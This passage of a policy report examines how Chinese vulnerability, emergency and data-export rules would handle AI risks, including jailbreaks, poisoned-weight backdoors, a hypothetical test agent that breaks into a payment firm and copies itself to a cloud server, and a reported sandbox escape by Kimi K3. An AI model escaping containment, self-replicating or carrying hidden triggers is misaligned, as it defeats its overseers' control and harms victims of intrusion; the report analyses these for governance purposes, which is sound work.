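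That is a reasonable inference, but the study did not trace any single report from a company to an attack. Cary and Del Rosso could not establish who sees which reports because they could not log in to the platform, which is open only from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. and only to Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number. Their evidence on foreign companies is also thin. One firm told them that it was reporting flaws in its own products to the platform, received no information about flaws others had found in them, and was getting fewer reports from China than before.

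Other evidence shows that the security services have used such information. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the Ministry of State Security was delaying the publication of serious flaws in its own database, the CNNVD, so that hackers could use them. Insurance Journal (2025) describes leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, in which employees mentioned a request to the Ministry of Public Security for flaws discovered at a Chinese hacking contest, which suggests that the police were receiving the contest's results. Neither case involved the compulsory reports. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called the new rules a "likely" cause, but it had less than a year of data.

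Some American accounts go further. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, treats the law as a way to turn the whole cybersecurity industry into a weapon. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'* presents it as established that reports are shared with state hackers. The published evidence supports the more cautious conclusion that the security services can probably see many of the reports and have good reason to use them.

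The effect on defenders is easier to measure. From 2018 to 2020, CNCERT published a few hundred entries a year in its public database of flaws in industrial control systems, which run factories and power plants. In 2022 it published ten. Cary and Del Rosso think CNCERT was waiting for fixes before publishing. They also suspect that the ministry was not telling manufacturers about the flaws, because otherwise manufacturers should have fixed more of them and CNCERT should have published more entries.

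### How China defends the system

Chinese officials mostly defend the system as a way to coordinate repairs. On 10 November 2026 the ministry's platform and 17 other vulnerability platforms signed a code of conduct covering every stage from collecting a report to publishing it. According to IT之家's *360、阿里云等首批 18 家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026), the organisers said such platforms link researchers with product providers so that they can find risks, share information and respond together. This description explains the benefit of an orderly channel but does not address the charge that hackers have access to it.

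The Atlantic Council study contains a better defence of the 2021 regulations. If security companies can see the reports, they can write rules to detect attacks before a fix exists, whereas American companies often learn of a flaw only when it becomes public or when someone attacks a customer. The ministry also has a team that helps mobile app developers fix flaws. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that security companies see all the reports, but they accept that the advantage would be significant.

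Keeping details quiet until a fix is ready is also normal in other countries. When the ministry consulted on a draft in 2019, foreign trade associations did not object to managed disclosure. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry letter on Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Administrative Regulation* (2019), they asked the ministry to follow the relevant international standards. Other countries' security services also find and buy flaws for hacking. China's system differs because companies must report flaws in their products to the state, often before they have had time to fix them.

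### Four flaws in an AI system

The Provisions do not define a vulnerability. The test used by CVE, the international catalogue of software flaws, is whether a weakness in a product compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. The table uses this test as a guide when applying the Provisions to four kinds of AI flaw.

| Flaw | Is it a network product vulnerability? | What "fixing" would mean | If the weights are already public |
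|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in model-serving software | Yes | Correct the code and distribute an update | The update still works, because the weights are sound |
| Jailbreak | Doubtful, unless it exposes data or systems | Add filters or retrain, usually with partial success | Users can keep the old version or remove its safeguards |
| Hidden backdoor in weights | Probably | Retrain or replace the model | Users must delete their copies, and have good reason to |
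| Dangerous capability | No | Restrict access or try to remove the ability | Nobody can recall the copies |

Model-serving software runs a model on a server and passes users' requests to it. If a specially written request let a stranger take control of the server, the Provisions would apply as they do to any other program. The company that provides the software would have two days to report the flaw, and would then send an update to its customers. The main complication is that volunteers in several countries maintain much of this software, so it may be unclear who the provider is.

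A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that jailbreaks look like vulnerabilities but do not meet the CVE definition. NVIDIA sells AI products and would benefit from a narrow definition, but the argument is sound for a chatbot that only gives a forbidden answer, because nobody has broken into anything. It is weaker for an AI agent with access to a company's email. If a prompt makes that agent send private messages to a stranger, it has breached confidentiality, and regulators could treat the agent as a faulty product.

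Companies that offer chatbots online could also argue that the Provisions do not apply to them, because the Provisions cover network "products" and the Cybersecurity Law refers to "products" and "services" separately. They could say that a chatbot running on their own servers is a service, unlike a model that people download.

Even if the Provisions applied, the two-day reporting deadline would be hard to apply to jailbreaks. Users can reword a blocked prompt in countless ways, so a popular service might have to report new versions every day. Fixes also rarely work completely, which makes it hard to say when a researcher may publish. If the weights are public, anyone can keep using the unrepaired version, and the developer might claim indefinitely that the flaw remains unfixed.

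The case for covering a hidden backdoor is stronger. Someone who tampers with a model's training data might teach it to write insecure code whenever a certain company's name appears. The model would behave normally in most tests, and the attacker could later exploit the code. NVIDIA also puts poisoned training data outside the CVE definition, but this backdoor would damage the integrity of the systems of the model's users much as malicious software does.

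The industry ministry has shown that it reads "vulnerability" broadly. On 8 July 2026 its platform warned of a "backdoor" in Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic. HK01's *中國工信部稱AI編程工具Claude模型存在安全後門隱患 危害嚴重* reports that when a user connected through a proxy, the tool checked for a Chinese time zone and the addresses of Chinese AI laboratories, then sent the result to Anthropic through tiny changes to the punctuation of a date. The head of Claude Code said the feature was an experiment to stop unauthorised resale and the copying of Anthropic's models, and that a new version would remove it. The ministry thus treated a deliberate feature as a vulnerability, although the feature was in ordinary code rather than in a model.

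In that case, the ministry could tell users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade. A backdoor in weights would be harder to repair because engineers cannot find and delete a faulty line of code. They would have to retrain the model or return to an earlier copy, then check that the trigger no longer worked. If the weights were public, other developers might already have built products on them. The duty to tell affected users would be valuable because they would be the victims and would want to act. But they would need the warning at once, and a researcher who wanted to publish it before a fix existed would first have to go through the provider, the ministry and the police.

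A dangerous capability is not a vulnerability in this sense, because the product does what its developer built it to do. China certifies one such capability, finding software flaws, as a mark of quality. In October 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology announced that a system from the security company 360 had passed its new assessment of AI agents that do this. According to 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026), the assessment covers 12 requirements, including accuracy, task difficulty and how independently the agent works. A developer whose model did well would be more likely to advertise the result than to report it as a defect.

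The Provisions would still apply to flaws that such a model finds in other products. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, but it had published only 53 of them by mid-August 2026, according to its public ledger. Several of the published entries, on products such as Linux and Apple's Safari, have numbers from the Ministry of State Security's database as well as CVE numbers. The ministry's numbers do not show when it learned of the flaws, because its database also copies public information. The ledger does not show which government bodies, if any, have seen the unpublished flaws.

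The Provisions would do no more than the incident rules about a model that can help make a pathogen. If officials stretched the definition of a vulnerability to cover such cases, the limits on publication and the ban on sharing information overseas would apply to them too. A Chinese developer might then be unable to warn a foreign laboratory whose model had the same ability.

### China's AI vulnerability databases

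By 2026 Chinese agencies had begun to build separate databases for AI. The CNNVD reported a surge of AI-related flaws over ten days in late March, according to Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026). In April it started a national AI security vulnerability database, the AIVD. The security company Venustech, one of the first firms chosen to support it, says its work includes submitting and verifying flaws, regularly assessing AI vulnerabilities and helping with emergencies. Chongqing Daily confirms that the list of supporting firms was announced at a conference in the city on 22 September.

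At a government press conference on 26 August, a deputy industry minister spoke of building and using a vulnerability database for AI products, Cover News reported. An alliance on AI vulnerabilities, formed by July, also aims to standardise how its members find, report, disclose and share flaws, according to the technology site ITBear.

None of these bodies appears to have published a definition that settles whether a jailbreak or a dangerous capability counts as a vulnerability. In its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology acknowledged that AI is harder to test than earlier technology and that traditional security management is difficult to adapt to it. The new databases may therefore collect mostly conventional bugs in AI software at first.

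It is more worrying that the CNNVD was chosen to run the AIVD, because the CNNVD belongs to the Ministry of State Security. Cary and Del Rosso found that the CNNVD sets quotas for the companies that support its main database. A company in the top tier had to employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. From the quotas, they calculated that 151 companies had to submit a total of at least 1,955 flaws a year to the ministry. If the AIVD works in a similar way, China's intelligence service will be among the first to learn of many weaknesses in Chinese and foreign AI systems.

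### Is this a good precedent?

The best argument for copying the Provisions is that flaws would be reported quickly. A company has little commercial reason to reveal a flaw that nobody else has noticed, and a duty to report within two days removes the choice. Early reports matter even more for AI because many products rely on the same model. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes a voluntary alternative, FLARE-AI, an open-source platform that lets users report AI flaws to developers and agencies. This avoids the coercion of the Chinese system, but a laboratory could still choose not to report a flaw.

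Companies must report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry, but CNCERT and the Ministry of State Security also run databases and encourage submissions, which reduces the advantage of a single channel. Cary and Del Rosso see signs of a turf dispute between the agencies. AI developers may soon face overlapping channels too, because two national AI databases are under different ministries.

The Provisions could also discourage useful research. In December 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for failing to report a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software. Alibaba Cloud did not provide that software, so the case suggests that the ministry expects more than the text requires. Academics who study jailbreaks publish their methods so that others can test their own models, and many would stop if they risked a similar penalty. American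 restrictions can discourage disclosure too. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022), as summarised by Cary and Del Rosso, found that restrictions on certain Chinese firms had already reduced the number of flaws those firms reported abroad.

The risk of offensive use depends on the type of flaw. A bug in server software becomes much less useful to a hacker once users install an update, often within days or weeks. A backdoor in publicly released model weights, or a way to hijack a popular foreign AI agent, could remain useful for much longer because repairs are slow and incomplete. Foreign developers would also be less willing to work with a Chinese reporting centre if they thought an intelligence agency was reading their submissions.

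Regulators could keep the requirement to report within two days and drop much of the rest. They could store AI reports with a body that has no role in hacking, limit who sees them, and set a deadline for warning users even if no fix exists. Dangerous capabilities would need a separate type of report that gives the test results and the developer's safeguards but leaves out the harmful instructions. Sending a working recipe for a pathogen to dozens of technical partners would create a new danger, regardless of their intentions.

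## Which agencies would lead the response?

As of late November 2026, no published Chinese text appeared to name a single lead agency for a frontier AI emergency. In October the Party leadership and the State Council issued 19 economic measures that repeat the call for AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response. According to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*, the measures leave government agencies to work out enforcement and companies' responsibilities. A State Council meeting on 16 October called for better assessment of AI risks but did not say who should do it, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会* (2026). In November the National Data Administration proposed that AI companies set up emergency procedures, but *國家數據局擬完善數據規則* (2026), from the Hong Kong news service etnet, describes these as part of the controls on prohibited or infringing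 output.

### The candidates

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States. The agencies that can give orders know too little about frontier models, while the people who know most about testing them usually lack that authority. The table lists the main Chinese candidates to lead a response, with blind spots inferred from each body's usual work.

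| Body | Basis for its claim | Technical arm | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Coordinates cybersecurity under the Cybersecurity Law; registers generative AI services | CNCERT, TC260 | Models with no public users |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Regulates telecoms; receives reports under the 2021 vulnerability rules | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Dangers in an industry it promotes |
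| Ministry of Public Security | Investigates cybercrime; enforces network security grades | Its Third Research Institute | Harm that no person intended |
| Ministry of State Security | Counter-espionage and state security laws | The CNNVD vulnerability database | Accidents with no foreign enemy |
| Ministry of Emergency Management | Emergency Response Law, mainly for accidents and natural disasters | National command headquarters, rescue teams | Events with no physical site |
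| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning; no emergency statute of its own | None for testing models | Risks that seem small beside growth |
| Health and biosecurity authorities | Biosecurity Law and infectious disease law | Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention | The model behind an outbreak |
| Party commissions on cyberspace and national security | Party leadership, which national laws recognise | Mostly the agencies below them | Whatever those agencies don't report |

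The CAC has the strongest claim to lead when an AI system attacks networks, because its Party counterpart already heads the response to cybersecurity incidents. But its leadership is closely tied to content security. Zhuang Rongwen, who has run the CAC since 2018, also directs the office of the Party's cyberspace commission and is a deputy head of its Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society. Those three jobs would give him good access to top leaders but also many other responsibilities.

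The police know more about AI agents than their general mandate suggests. According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025), the Ministry of Public Security's Third Research Institute helped write a 2025 white paper on the subject with China Telecom, Huawei and several universities. But Chinese criminal law generally punishes hacking only when someone intended it, so the police might have no suspect if an agent broke into a company against its developer's wishes.

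Despite its name, the Ministry of Emergency Management has one of the weaker claims to lead the response. The State Council's plan for the emergency system up to 2030 concentrates on workplace safety and natural disasters, according to etnet's *國務院印發《現代化應急體系建設「十五五」規劃》* (2026). Asia Society does not list the ministry among the bodies with a stake in frontier AI. The ministry would become important if an AI system cut off a city's power, because it could run a command centre and send rescuers, but other agencies would have to deal with the AI system itself.

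The National Development and Reform Commission has gained influence over AI policy, mostly through its work on data centres, chips and industrial planning. According to IT之家, one of its officials spoke at a press conference on 3 November about job losses, tracing people who misuse AI, and using the technology in mines and disaster relief. The commission would probably want a say before anyone shut down a model that many businesses relied on.

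The Party's central commissions rank above the ministries. Since January 2026, Article 3 of the Cybersecurity Law has stated that cybersecurity work follows the Party's leadership, a change that Zhang Linghan, who led the Scholars' Draft, describes as a political guarantee. The provision confirms that the Party has final authority, but it doesn't specify which agency a laboratory should contact.

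### The state security minister's article

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made the most prominent recent case for a stronger security role in an article published on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the CAC manages. The article begins with eight points of guidance from Xi. One of them treats innovation as the main driving force and security as the "baseline requirement", as translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026).

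Chen's six risks include cyberattacks and large data leaks, but not loss of control. On cyberattacks, he cited Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage in which AI fights AI, according to HK01. He blamed the data leaks partly on Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign AI products. He also listed foreign technology controls, laws that lag behind the technology, and the use of AI in war, for which he pointed to the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

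China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the minister proposed closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews and a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings. He also wanted specific laws on AI research, development, use and oversight. Because these laws would cover research, they could apply to an AI agent that escapes during a test.

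Press accounts of the article do not name the agency that would run the platform. If Chen's own ministry ran it, AI developers would be sending early warnings of their models' weaknesses to an intelligence service, the same problem as with China's vulnerability databases. The CAC would worry foreign companies less, though it might share the information anyway.

*China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, concludes that Chen sees AI mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, likewise said that China approaches AI safety as a contest with adversaries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, read Chen's article as a call for Beijing to move faster in using AI to find weaknesses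 and defend itself. *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea* (Dima, 2026) reports both views. They are compatible, and both suggest that a ministry investigating an escaped Chinese model would look first for foreign involvement. It would sometimes find it, since outsiders can hijack agents, but in other cases the search would lose time.

### The first 18 hours of an escape

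Suppose a laboratory in Beijing is testing an unreleased agent. At 2 a.m. an engineer notices that it has spent an hour inside a Shenzhen payment company's systems. It has also started a copy of itself on a cloud company's server.

The laboratory can stop its own test and cancel the agent's credentials without asking anyone, but it has to call the cloud company to stop the copy. It should also call the payment company, which may not know about the intrusion, although no AI rule expressly requires a developer to warn the victim.

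By 2.15 a.m. the laboratory has to decide which officials to tell. The Emergency Response Law requires it to report the escape only if the escape could cause serious social harm, and lets it choose which offices to call. A cautious manager would call the 12387 network incident line and the Beijing police, but a less cautious one might decide that the harm is not serious and wait until morning.

The payment company would have either one or four hours to report the intrusion, starting when it learns of it. If the company counts as critical infrastructure, it would report to the police and the department that protects its sector. Otherwise, it would report to the cyberspace office in Guangdong province if the damage is serious enough. By 6.30 a.m., the authorities in Beijing and Guangdong may each know only part of what happened.

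Meanwhile the cloud company wants an official order before it touches a customer's server. Several authorities could plausibly give one:

- Cybersecurity officials can require network operators to take technical measures that remove a danger and stop it from spreading.
- The police can seize the server as evidence if they open a criminal case.
- The government in charge can halt the use of equipment under the Emergency Response Law, once it treats the event as an accident.

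Officials can't choose between these powers until they decide what kind of event they face. The CAC's control of registration wouldn't help with an unreleased agent. Police orders would probably come first, since cloud companies are used to receiving them.

At 8 a.m. the case moves to the central government because it involves two provinces. The Party's central cyberspace office coordinates the response, as it would for any large network incident. The CAC's experts want to warn other laboratories that use the same testing software. But state security officers suspect that a foreign intelligence service planted the instructions that triggered the agent, and they want to keep the incident quiet while they investigate.

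Chinese ministries of equal rank cannot give each other orders. The central cyberspace office can try to broker a compromise, but it shares its staff with the CAC, so state security officers may not see it as neutral. The dispute would then go up to the Party commissions. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds positions in both the cyberspace and the national security commissions, according to Asia Society. That makes him a likely person to settle the dispute, with Xi above him.

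If they approved a limited warning at 8 p.m., that would be quick for a dispute between two powerful agencies. But the other laboratories would still have been running the same software for 18 hours after the engineer first saw the problem.

### If the threat is biological

In a second version, the laboratory checks the records of a chatbot it has already released and finds that a customer has obtained detailed help with growing a dangerous virus. The cybersecurity plan does not apply because nobody has broken into a network, but Article 14 of the Interim Measures on generative AI does. Under that article, a provider that discovers a customer using its service for illegal activity must restrict or cut off that customer, keep the records and report to the "relevant competent authorities". These authorities are not specified in the article.

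The police would be the natural choice to lead because there is a suspect to find, but they would need virologists to tell them whether the advice could work. The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, helps by setting up a coordination mechanism that includes the health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs departments and the military. It also puts the central national security leadership in charge of the most important decisions. Biosecurity therefore has a clearer chain of command than AI.

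Asia Society finds that Chinese AI testing institutions do not appear to have built working relationships with biosecurity bodies comparable to those the US government's testing centre has. It also says that the US nuclear security agency has assessed Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024, which gave nuclear specialists regular practice with AI. If China has no equivalent, its virologists and AI experts would meet for the first time during the emergency.

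The agencies would have to decide separately what to do about the customer and what to do about the chatbot. The police could arrest the customer without doing anything about the chatbot, which might then give the same help to someone else. The CAC would be best placed to order the company to suspend or repair the service, but it would need to hear from the police quickly and accept the virologists' judgment. Suspending the service would be a harder decision if the model also ran hospital software, because it could hurt patients.

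### If the weights are already abroad

A case from August 2026 gives some idea of how Beijing handles an open model's misbehaviour in a foreign test. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports that Frontier Security, an American research company, said Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a UK AI Security Institute test sandbox without trying to breach other companies' websites.

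No Chinese agency appears to have commented publicly on the case. Moonshot did not immediately respond to questions, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. The closest thing to an official reaction was Wang Lihong's general warning on 1 September about models that get around sandboxes, but reports of her remarks do not connect them with Kimi. According to Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Beijing has dismissed some foreign AI warnings as "fearmongering", and Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to run into the kind of risk Americans debate. Attitudes like these may help explain the silence, as may the fact that nobody outside the test was hurt.

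Other evidence suggests that the case deserves attention but not alarm. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a study of cyberattack ability, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Frontier Security's founder nevertheless called it "a very good hacking model" because it lacked cyber guardrails. Anyone can download Kimi K3, and a weaker model with fewer restraints can still be useful to an attacker.

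If someone abroad used such a model to attack a foreign hospital, the Chinese agencies with the most power at home would have few ways to shut it down. The CAC could tell the developer to suspend its own service and ask Chinese platforms to remove the weights, but it could not give orders to a British or American hosting site. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs would speak for China, but Asia Society says the ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI.

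The Ministry of Commerce has a more practical tool in export controls. In October it and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies, some of them related to large models and agents, to China's list of controlled exports. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release, according to Lianhe Zaobao. The ministries might therefore be able to delay a future release, but they could do nothing about weights already downloaded. Even the new US-China alert channel would not settle who speaks for Beijing. Public statements had not identified who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

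### Can the Party override the divisions?

Asia Society describes China's AI governance as "fragmented by design". Xi has divided responsibility for AI among senior leaders. Ding Xuexiang oversees science policy and economic planning, Zhang Guoqing oversees industry, and Cai Qi oversees security and the internet. Agencies with overlapping mandates also check one another's power. This protects Xi from an overly powerful subordinate, but it leaves nobody below him fully responsible for dealing with a dangerous model.

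The argument mainly explains why talks with the United States may produce little, though the briefing also says that mistrust and rivalry remain fundamental. It is less certain that the same divisions between ministries would paralyse China in an emergency. Negotiators can wait months for ministries to agree, but when a crisis threatens the Party's authority, its leaders can call those ministries together and tell them what to do.

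Some of the best evidence for this opposing view comes from the same briefing, which predicts that the CAC's assessments of AI threats will reach the top leadership quickly because Cai sits above the cyberspace system. VOA also notes that centralised control allows Beijing to impose national requirements relatively fast. Regulators did hold back chatbots in 2023 and restrict the OpenClaw agent in 2026, but both cases involved products that were already public, and the chatbot delay lasted for months. These cases show that Beijing is willing to stop an AI product, but they are weaker evidence that it could stop an unknown one overnight.

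Party coordination is good at settling disputes between agencies, but it can't replace a report that a laboratory never sent or show leaders whether a model's advice about a virus is sound. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, says both governments would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two countries could alert each other. The same condition applies to alerts within China.

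The fragmentation argument is therefore most convincing for the first few hours, before senior leaders know that anything is wrong. In the Beijing scenario, the Party could settle the dispute over warnings by the evening, but it was not involved when the laboratory chose whom to call at 2 a.m. or when the cloud company waited for an order. Beijing could fix much of this without deciding which ministry should govern AI. It could name one office to take the first call and let that office order a stop of, say, 24 hours while more senior officials work out who is in charge.

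## What AI risk information may leave China?

The Beijing laboratory whose agent escaped might also want to warn American developers who use the same testing software. No Chinese law specifically forbids this, but the laboratory would have to check its message against rules on state secrets, data exports, espionage and technology exports, as well as the ban on sending undisclosed vulnerabilities abroad. Different authorities enforce these rules, and the more technical detail a message contains, the more of the rules are likely to apply.

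### State secrets and "work secrets"

China revised its State Secrets Law in February 2024, and the new version took effect that May. In Lexis China's translation, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), Article 2 defines state secrets as matters vital to national security and interests, "as identified by legal procedures". Article 13 covers secrets "concerning science and technology". Under Article 15, the national secrecy administration decides the scope of secrets, alone or with other central bodies.

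A private company's discovery that its model can help someone grow a virus, however alarming, becomes a state secret only if someone with the authority to classify it does so. This is more likely if the company was testing the model for the military. A regulator could also classify the incident after the company reports it. When an agency is unsure whether information is secret, the implementing regulation requires it to protect the information first and then ask the secrecy authorities. This can take a few weeks, by which time an urgent warning might be useless.

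Article 64 of the revised law added "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could have an adverse effect if disclosed. *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets*, a note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, points out that the law does not define them clearly. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the category mainly concerns government bodies and related entities, and that civil servants have had to keep work secrets since 2005. On this reading, the rule restricts a CNCERT official more than a DeepSeek engineer. It could still be a serious obstacle, because CNCERT is well placed to alert foreign response teams. It is less clear how far the rule applies to state-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

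### Important data and users' records

The Data Security Law of 2021 protects "important data" as well as personal information. The CAC defines the term broadly as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Article 21 requires regions and ministries to list the important data in their fields, and Article 31 leaves most of the export rules to the CAC.

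Under the CAC's 2022 measures, a company must pass a security assessment before it sends important data abroad. The provincial cyberspace office has five working days to check the application. The national CAC then has seven to accept it and normally another 45 to decide, so the process can take more than eleven weeks.

The CAC relaxed these rules in March 2024. Companies now have to treat data as important for this purpose only if the authorities have told them or publicly announced that it is. Data from academic cooperation is exempt if it contains no personal information or important data. A university could therefore usually send a foreign partner a table of test scores without asking the CAC.

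Chat logs are harder to share because users may have entered names, addresses or medical details. Most companies can send ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people a year abroad without an assessment. Sensitive information normally requires a standard contract or certification, or an assessment if it covers 10,000 people or more. But the 2024 rules make an exception for emergencies in which a company has to send personal information abroad to protect someone's life, health or property. If a customer seemed to be planning a poisoning in another country, this exception would plausibly cover the customer's chat logs, provided they contained no important data.

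Whether information may leave China also depends on who receives it. Article 36 of the Data Security Law prohibits anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the "competent authorities". The article does not name these authorities or set a deadline for their decision. Violators face fines of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) if the consequences are serious. The article would not cover a warning to a private developer. It probably would not cover one to a foreign AI safety institute that only tests models, but it might if the recipient were a regulator that can fine companies.

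### When sharing could count as espionage

The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, covers more than classified material. In the official translation, China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), Article 4(3) defines espionage to include illegally providing "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests". A Chinese researcher can commit this offence by colluding with any overseas organisation or individual, not just a spy agency.

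The word "illegally" offers some protection, since a researcher who shares only what other laws allow should be safe. But the law does not say which data relate to national interests. The law firm Pillsbury concludes that the revision gave such information the same protection as state secrets. The state-run Global Times (2024), however, wrote that the revision had clarified which activities are lawful. That is fair for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which the law now lists expressly, but not for documents and data.

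Officials may also decide whether material was secret only after a researcher has sent it. Under Article 38, if a possible crime is involved, national or provincial secrecy departments can determine whether the material was a state secret or intelligence and assess the harm. They are supposed to establish what the material already was, not classify it retroactively, but the effect is much the same for a researcher who had no way to check beforehand. Researchers also face a personal risk, because Article 33 lets the Ministry of State Security stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if it thinks they may harm national security abroad.

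### Export controls on AI

In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the export control list, including some that matter for safety work. Six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The proposal was still a draft when Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described it on 20 November. The Russian news site CNews, citing a Reuters source, reported that the authorities might approve it before the end of the year.

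Developers would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- It took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no released Chinese model estimated to have passed the first test, but found four that had passed the second, including Kimi K3. The rankings in the third test include safety performance, so a developer could need a licence because its model was unusually safe.

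Giving a foreign customer a model's weights is an export, but letting the customer use the model through the developer's website or programming interface is not, because the customer does not receive the technology. A Chinese developer could therefore let a British safety institute send test questions to an unreleased model online without a licence, but would need one to give the institute a copy. A copy would be more useful because testers could study how the model works inside and see what it does without its safeguards.

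The draft would ban exports of AI that writes and adapts malicious code, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A test score is not such a technology, but a detailed account of how testers got a model to write the code might come close to being one. The biomedical part of the draft would ban exports of techniques for giving pathogens new abilities, which could cover a chat log that explains one. These limits are easy to defend, but the safety case for restricting tools that detect deepfakes is harder to see. Some of the most accurate tools would need an export licence, and others would be banned.

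CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the current list, notes that the list does not explain how officials review applications. Under measures from 2009, provincial commerce and science departments have 30 working days to decide whether to allow an export in principle. The exporter then submits the signed contract, and officials have another 15 working days to issue the licence.

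One part of the October announcement is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, among other cases. They must judge for themselves whether they need to register, and the form includes a field for the technology's secrecy grade. Registration seems quick so far. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to a state broadcaster's social media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

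### What a laboratory could send

The table applies these rules to five kinds of information that a Chinese company might want to share.

| Information | Main rules | Can the company share it freely? | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning, such as "agents can escape from this type of sandbox" | State Secrets Law, Arts. 2 and 13; Counter-Espionage Law, Art. 4 | Usually, if nobody has classified it | Whether officials would later connect it with national security |
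| Incident summary | The same, plus Art. 64 on work secrets if an agency shares it | Often, if it leaves out personal details and unfixed flaws | Whether the facts became secret after the company reported them; whether damage to critical infrastructure is important data |
| Evaluation results | Data Security Law, Arts. 21 and 31; export control list | Scores, usually; detailed methods, less clearly | When a description of a test becomes controlled technology |
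| Logs containing user data | Personal information and data export rules; Data Security Law, Art. 36 | Only within the exemptions, or after removing identities and any important data | How officials would read the emergency exception; which foreign bodies count as law enforcement |
| Model weights or exploit details | Export control list; 2021 vulnerability rules, Art. 9 | Published weights, yes; unpublished weights on the list, only after registration; undisclosed flaws, only to the product's provider | The final thresholds, and who decides which models are in the top ten |

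The Beijing laboratory could send a useful first warning without logs or code. It could write that an unreleased agent had found a password in a log file and used it to escape a common type of sandbox, and advise others to remove passwords from their test systems. If the escape depended on an unfixed flaw in the testing software, the laboratory could describe the flaw only to the software's provider and would have to rely on the provider to warn other users.

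### Do vague rules stop people from sharing?

There is good reason to expect that they do. A laboratory that warns foreigners takes on a legal risk, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Its lawyers will rarely get into trouble for advising it to stay silent. The American counterintelligence agency NCSC (2023) warned that the revised Counter-Espionage Law could create legal risks for academics and researchers because it left key terms undefined. The agency has an interest in discouraging contact with China, but the official text does leave those terms undefined.

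There is less evidence of changed behaviour, and the clearest case comes from shipping. Ships broadcast their positions openly to avoid collisions. In November 2021, as a new personal information law took effect, CNN reported that the signals foreign tracking companies received from Chinese waters had fallen by nearly 90% in three weeks. Analysts thought Chinese suppliers had stopped selling the data out of caution. Chinese state media had also reported that officials were removing some receiving stations for security reasons, so caution was probably not the only cause.

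The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. This suggests that officials worry about informal contact, but it does not show that anyone withheld a safety warning. Most Chinese developers have not published risk evaluations, but that is even weaker evidence, because companies also keep bad results quiet to protect their reputations.

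### What China already shares

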